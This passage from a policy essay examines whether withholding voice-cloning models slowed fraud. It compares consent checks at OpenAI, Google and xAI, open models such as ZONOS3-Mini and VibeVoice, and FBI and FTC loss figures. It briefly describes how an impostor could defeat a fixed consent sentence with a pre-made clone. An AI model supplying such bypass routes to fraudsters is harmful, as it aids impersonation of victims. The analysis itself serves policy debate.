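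The service offers what OpenAI withheld in 2024, but probably uses different technology. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide linked custom voices to the newer models gpt-4o-mini-tts and gpt-realtime-2, without mentioning Voice Engine. The guide also listed a 30-second limit for the speech sample, which OpenAI had raised to 60 seconds by October.

On 16 October 2026 OpenAI added a second kind of custom voice, which it generates from a written description such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". The two kinds have very different conditions.

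| | Voice copied from a recording | Voice made from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Customers OpenAI has approved | All API customers |
| What the customer supplies | A consent recording and a sample of at most 60 seconds | Up to 2,000 characters of text |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |

To copy a voice, a customer uploads a consent recording and a speech sample. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed sentence in one of sixteen languages, stating that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. OpenAI requires the same person to speak in both recordings.

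Like Microsoft's ban on existing recordings, this check blocks the easiest kind of abuse, because hardly any existing recordings include the consent sentence. It also implements the speaker verification that OpenAI proposed in 2024. OpenAI's guide to custom voices does not mention the other proposal, the no-go list.

An impostor could use an open model to clone the victim's voice and read the consent sentence, then submit the recording as genuine. The sentence never changes, so the impostor could prepare the recording in advance, whereas Meta's Audiobox demo changed its prompt every few moments. Whether this would work depends on how well OpenAI detects synthetic speech, and the company's guide gives no figures on that. Even if it worked, the impostor would gain little, because they would already have a usable clone and would need an approved account to get a better one.

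A speaker might also agree to less than the sentence implies. The sentence names OpenAI but not the customer, and sets no limit on what the synthetic voice can later be used to say. An actor who records it for one advertisement needs a separate contract to prevent other uses.

The rules would also exclude some of the people who benefited from the preview. The young patient in Rhode Island had lost her fluent speech, so she might well have been unable to read the required sentence, and an old video from school could not contain it. OpenAI's guide describes no exception for such patients. An approved hospital would be limited to 20 voices.

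A voice made from a description needs no consent recording, because there is no speaker to copy. OpenAI prohibits requests to imitate a named person or a fictional character, and does not allow children's voices. A user could still describe a politician's accent, pitch and pace without giving the name, and the resulting voice might resemble the politician's. But words like "raspy" and "mid-range" leave out most of what makes a voice recognisable, so a description is much less useful to an impersonator than a few seconds of audio.

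### Open models without the cloning part

Other developers have since tried to withhold cloning while releasing the rest of a model. In July 2025 the French research lab Kyutai released a text-to-speech model that imitates the voice in a ten-second sample, but left out the component that converts the sample into numbers the model can use. Kyutai said it did this "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". It supplied a collection of ready-made voices instead and invited volunteers to donate more.

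Kyutai did not keep to this for long. Its *Text-to-speech* page presents Pocket TTS, a January 2026 model that runs on an ordinary computer processor. Anyone who installs it can clone a voice from any audio sample. The page gives no reason for the change.

Mistral, a French AI company, did something similar with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. The downloadable weights come with 20 preset voices. If a user supplies a recording to copy, the program stops with an error because Mistral left out the encoder that processes recordings, according to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* guide. Mistral's own paid service can adapt to a voice from three seconds of speech and costs $16 per million characters. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) gives no safety reason for leaving out the encoder. The omission may limit misuse, but it looks at least as much like a way to win paying customers.

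This approach depends on how the model is built. Kyutai and Mistral each had a trained component for reading the sample, which they could withhold. Microsoft could not do this with VALL-E because EnCodec was already public, and Meta could not do it with Voicebox because any audio program can compute a spectrogram. Even if a developer withholds the encoder, a skilled programmer with enough computing power might be able to train a replacement, so this is less secure than keeping the whole model on a server.

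AI labs held back more in two better-known cases than OpenAI did with Voice Engine. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for up to nine months over fears of misuse, then released them all. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its entire Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI's two posts on Voice Engine do not mention GPT-2. In 2024 Fortune compared Voice Engine with Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had also announced without releasing widely.

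## Open and commercial voice cloning, and whether it made the restraint pointless

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI could keep impostors from using their own models, but other developers already offered the same ability. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, several start-ups were selling voice cloning, and Fortune noted that some of their services were open to the public. The best known, ElevenLabs, had launched in January 2023, the same month Microsoft published the VALL-E paper. One argument that the restraint achieved nothing is that a fraudster who couldn't get Voice Engine could use ElevenLabs instead, so withholding the model hurt only people with honest uses for it.

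Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, described a general version of this argument years earlier, with voice cloning as their worked example. Some people think that where the incentives to build something are strong or the barriers low, misuse will come whatever researchers do, so restricting research is futile. They also describe a "defector problem", in which some labs agree to hold back and others can ignore the agreement to gain a competitive edge. Voice cloning fits both descriptions. The start-up Lyrebird was offering it in 2019, and the paper already cited a BBC News report of criminals using fake voices to steal money.

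The argument is partly inconsistent, though. If ElevenLabs was a good substitute for fraudsters, it was presumably a good substitute for film dubbers and patients too, so withholding Voice Engine did them little harm. The restraint could have been both useless against fraud and harmful to legitimate users only if the alternatives worked better for criminals than for everyone else. That may be true in some cases, since a hospital has to worry about consent and data protection and a fraudster doesn't, but the claim needs evidence.

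There is little evidence for some people's suspicion that labs call a model "too dangerous to release" to advertise it. OpenAI hoped to sell Voice Engine, but it may also have been worried about misuse. In Microsoft's case, the phrase came from journalists. Publicity can still do harm, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "attention hazard". News that voice cloning works may give criminals the idea of using it, and they can then look for a tool elsewhere. The same news may also prompt phone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number, so the net effect is unclear.

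Legal caution is a better-supported motive. Meta kept residents of Illinois and Texas out of its Audiobox demo, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, excludes Illinois from its cloning service. A large company has more to lose in court than a start-up. But this motive doesn't contradict the reasons Meta and OpenAI gave, since a company that fears lawsuits over impersonation is still worried about impersonation.

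### Marginal risk

Whether withholding a model was worthwhile depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm a release would add beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this risk. The first three are to identify the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of this harm already happens, and check how well existing defences cope. The remaining three are to look for evidence that the release adds to the harm, estimate how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

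Kapoor and colleagues, writing the month before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, applied these steps to one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For voice-cloning scams they chose Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper. They judged that it identified the threat and stated its assumptions clearly, but covered the other four steps only in part, with very little direct comparison between open models and the alternatives. They add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. Still, the paper did not establish how much an open cloning model would add to fraud.

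A model can add marginal risk even when a substitute exists. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, yet they concluded that open image generators added considerable risk, because people without any skill could now produce pictures of a specific person. Likewise, a cloning model could add to fraud even if a worse or more awkward one already existed. The marginal risk therefore depends on how good the alternatives were, how easy they were to use, and whether a better clone would have helped a criminal at all.

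### What people could buy

A few days after the Voice Engine preview, Andrew Grotto, a Stanford security researcher who had worked on cybersecurity policy for the Obama and Trump administrations, said OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by waiting for better guardrails. Wright (2024), in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, quoted Grotto but wrongly said that ElevenLabs and Speechify could not recreate a real person's voice, which made Voice Engine look more exceptional than it was.

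In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested cloning services from six companies, including both of those. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of an employee, which is what an impostor would have. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which the testers thought a user could easily get around. Lyrebird had made users speak particular phrases in 2019, a stricter check than those four services used six years later.

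The large AI companies that now sell cloning differ on this too. In September 2026 Google added voice cloning to its text-to-speech model Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which needs a 30-second sample of the voice. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports that the user must also supply a recording of the voice's owner giving consent, and that Google's system checks that the voice in it matches the sample. Google also watermarks the audio and attaches a record of where it came from.

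xAI makes it easier. Customers can upload a clip of any length up to 120 seconds and "immediately start using it", according to xAI's *Custom Voices*, a guide the company updated in October 2026. They can make 30 voices free of charge in its web console, while creating voices through the API requires an enterprise contract. The guide gives detailed advice about microphones and soft furnishings, but it does not mention consent. xAI may run a check in the console that the guide leaves out. If it doesn't, a short clip from somebody's podcast would be enough.

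One argument for the restraint is that gated access makes misuse traceable. A company that knows its customers and watermarks their audio can help investigators and close an account. A service open to anyone who ticks a box collects much less information. Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that many of the services it tested did not collect identifying information from customers who made clones. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on how these services work rather than on a record of frauds they have solved. It also applies only to criminals who choose a traceable service. While ElevenLabs required only a ticked box, OpenAI's checks mostly ensured that fraudsters would use another company's tool.

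### What people could download

Open models were slower to catch up. The unofficial copies of VALL-E were awkward to use and probably worse than the original. F5-TTS came close to Voicebox, but not until October 2024. After that, good open models appeared every few months.

Zyphra, a San Francisco company, released its first cloning model, Zonos, in early 2025, after training it on about 200,000 hours of speech. It ran faster than real time on a high-end gaming graphics card, according to The Decoder's *Zonos can clone your voice and is open source*. Zyphra chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Alibaba used the same licence in January 2026 for Qwen3-TTS, which clones a voice from three seconds of speech, as VALL-E had. Willison noted that anyone could try the cloning free on a web page. The smaller version is a 2.5-gigabyte download, and Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's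 new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, mentions a volunteer's version that needs about 1.9 gigabytes and no graphics card.

In June 2026 Zyphra released ZONOS2, a much larger model, again under Apache 2.0. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on more than six million hours of speech, a hundred times as much as Microsoft used for VALL-E. In November the company released ZONOS3-Mini, which is small enough to run inside a web browser. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* page suggests a voice sample of five to ten seconds. The model generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, and its most compressed version takes up 0.66 gigabytes.

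*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) compares ZONOS3-Mini with leading commercial services in English, German, Spanish and Chinese, first using clean recordings of people reading, then recordings from ordinary conditions.

| | Word error rate, clean | Speaker similarity, clean | Word error rate, ordinary | Speaker similarity, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs v4 | 2.07% | 82.9 | 2.97% | not reported |
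| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 2.49% | 85.0 | 3.30% | 76.4 |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 2.55% | 83.1 | 5.00% | 77.5 |

The similarity scores run from 0 to 100 and can't be compared with those for VALL-E and Voicebox, which came from a different speaker-recognition model. ZONOS3-Mini's scores are probably a little too high, because in the last stage of training Clark and colleagues rewarded the model for scoring well with the same speech recogniser and speaker-recognition model that they used in most of the test. The scores also don't directly measure how well a clone would deceive someone. In the full test, which covers 35 languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.4 on clean recordings, while real recordings of the same speakers scored 70.7, probably for the same reason that listeners rated VALL-E 2's clones above real speech.

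A free program on a phone now comes close to the services that companies pay for. The main difference is that ElevenLabs got noticeably more words right when cloning voices from ordinary recordings. A fraudster will usually have that kind of recording, but can generate a sentence several times and keep the best attempt.

A model that runs in the browser also removes the last point at which a developer could intervene. In *Клонирование голоса перебралось в телефон. Новая модель запускается прямо в браузере*, a news report on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) explains that neither the sample nor the generated speech has to leave the device, which makes the technology harder to control. The ZONOS3-Mini report has chapters on compression, training and speed, but none on misuse.

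Defenders of the restraint can reply that it kept easy, high-quality tools scarcer for a while. The evidence for this is decent among downloadable models. VALL-E was clearly ahead of the open YourTTS on audiobook speech, though less so on accented speech, and sixteen months passed before an open model roughly matched Voicebox. The argument is weaker for commercial services. OpenAI published no scores for Voice Engine, so nobody can say how much quality a fraudster lost by using ElevenLabs instead. By late 2026 such tools were no longer scarce, and holding back a model of VALL-E's quality today would achieve almost nothing.

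### VibeVoice, a release that Microsoft tried to undo

Microsoft itself released an open voice-cloning model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025, fourteen months after writing that it had no plans to widen access to VALL-E 2. VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft took the text-to-speech code down. According to the project log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), it did so because it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not say what they had done or how many cases it had found.

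By then Microsoft could no longer withdraw the model. Users had already backed up the code, and others uploaded the weights of the largest version again. One of these uploads, itself taken from another user's copy, was still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026. That November, Clark and colleagues could still test the largest version. Kapoor and colleagues had listed this inability to recall weights as one of the distinctive properties of open models.

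The safeguards had the same weakness. In the description that came with the weights, Microsoft listed an inaudible watermark and a log of requests, used to spot patterns of abuse. The log is no use when somebody runs the model at home, and a user who can edit the code can probably remove the watermarking step.

In May 2026 Microsoft's project page still linked to the weights of a smaller version of the text-to-speech model, but the code was still unavailable and the online trial was disabled. Microsoft had also become more careful about cloning. When Microsoft (2025) released a faster, smaller VibeVoice model in December 2025, it supplied the voices only in encoded form, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and told users who wanted a different voice to contact its team. Kyutai and Mistral took a similar approach when they left out the component that reads a speech sample.

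VibeVoice is some of the best evidence that releasing a good cloning model quickly leads to misuse. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk, because the people who misused it could have used F5-TTS or the first Zonos instead. To establish that risk, Microsoft would have had to show that some of them were new to cloning, or did something with VibeVoice that they couldn't do before.

Another hope was that early restraint would set a norm for later developers. Some do restrict cloning. OpenAI and Google require a consent recording that matches the sample, and Microsoft now withholds the cloning part of its small open model. But Alibaba and Zyphra gave cloning away, and Kyutai, which had held it back on grounds of consent, later released it. Mistral tightened control in October 2026 by offering Voxtral 3 without public weights, but its *Voxtral 3* announcement presents the model as a product for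 businesses and gives no safety reason. Any norm that exists covers companies that run cloning on their own servers, and they would have legal and commercial reasons to behave this way even if VALL-E and Voicebox had never existed.

### Whether criminals needed better clones

The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire are the best-known abuse of voice cloning from this period. They reached thousands of voters in January 2024, when only a few partners could use Voice Engine's custom voices. Whoever made the recording made it without the model OpenAI was holding back. A short recorded message from a famous person is easy to fake, though, because there are hours of good audio to copy and the listener can't ask questions.

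In ordinary fraud, the figures on cloned voices are small compared with those on impersonation as a whole. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, almost 20 percent more than the year before. This covers every form of impersonation, including text messages about unpaid road tolls. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* adds that some of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert, often apparently from a bank. The victim has usually never heard the bank employee's voice, so the criminal doesn't need to clone it.

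The FBI first counted AI-linked complaints separately in its report on 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The classic voice-cloning fraud, in which a relative seems to call in distress, accounted for just over $5 million of the $893 million, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. Businesses lost another $30 million or so to criminals who used AI-written emails and cloned voices to trick them into sending money, but the FBI doesn't separate the emails from the voices. Businesses lost about $3 billion to this type of fraud altogether, with or without AI.

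These numbers are certainly too low. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official said that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones. The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148 billion, about seven times what people reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). At the same ratio, distress scams with cloned voices would have cost around $35 million. The real ratio could be higher, since a victim who believed the voice may never learn that it was synthetic. But the FTC's total for reported impostor fraud is still about a hundred times the $35 million estimate.

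The figures suggest that the quality of voice clones has not limited most fraud, though they don't show that quality is irrelevant. Criminals do well with text messages, fake caller numbers and strangers' voices, and a distress call over a bad phone line gives the victim little chance to compare the voice with the real one. The University of Cincinnati's *How AI voice cloning, similar voices increase persuasion* describes research in which the marketing scholar Kimberly Hyun analysed more than 7,000 pitches from the television show *Shark Tank* and ran four experiments with advertisements. Speakers persuaded people more when their voices resembled the listener's own. The work shows that the sound of a voice affects trust, but it doesn't show how exact a clone has to be, because Hyun compared speakers with listeners rather than clones with the people they imitate.

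Low losses in 2025 could also mean that the restraint worked by giving banks, lawmakers and the public time to prepare, but there is little sign that it had this effect. Ovadya and Whittlestone's main answer to the charge of futility was that slowing a technology down can help, even if it arrives in the end, provided that people build defences in the meantime. The American ban on AI voices in scam calls came after the Biden calls and before OpenAI's appeal for new policies, so lawmakers seem to have reacted to an abuse rather than used the delay to prepare. Some banks still accepted a voice as proof of identity in July 2025, even though anyone could download F5-TTS by then and ElevenLabs had been cloning voices for the public for two and a half years.
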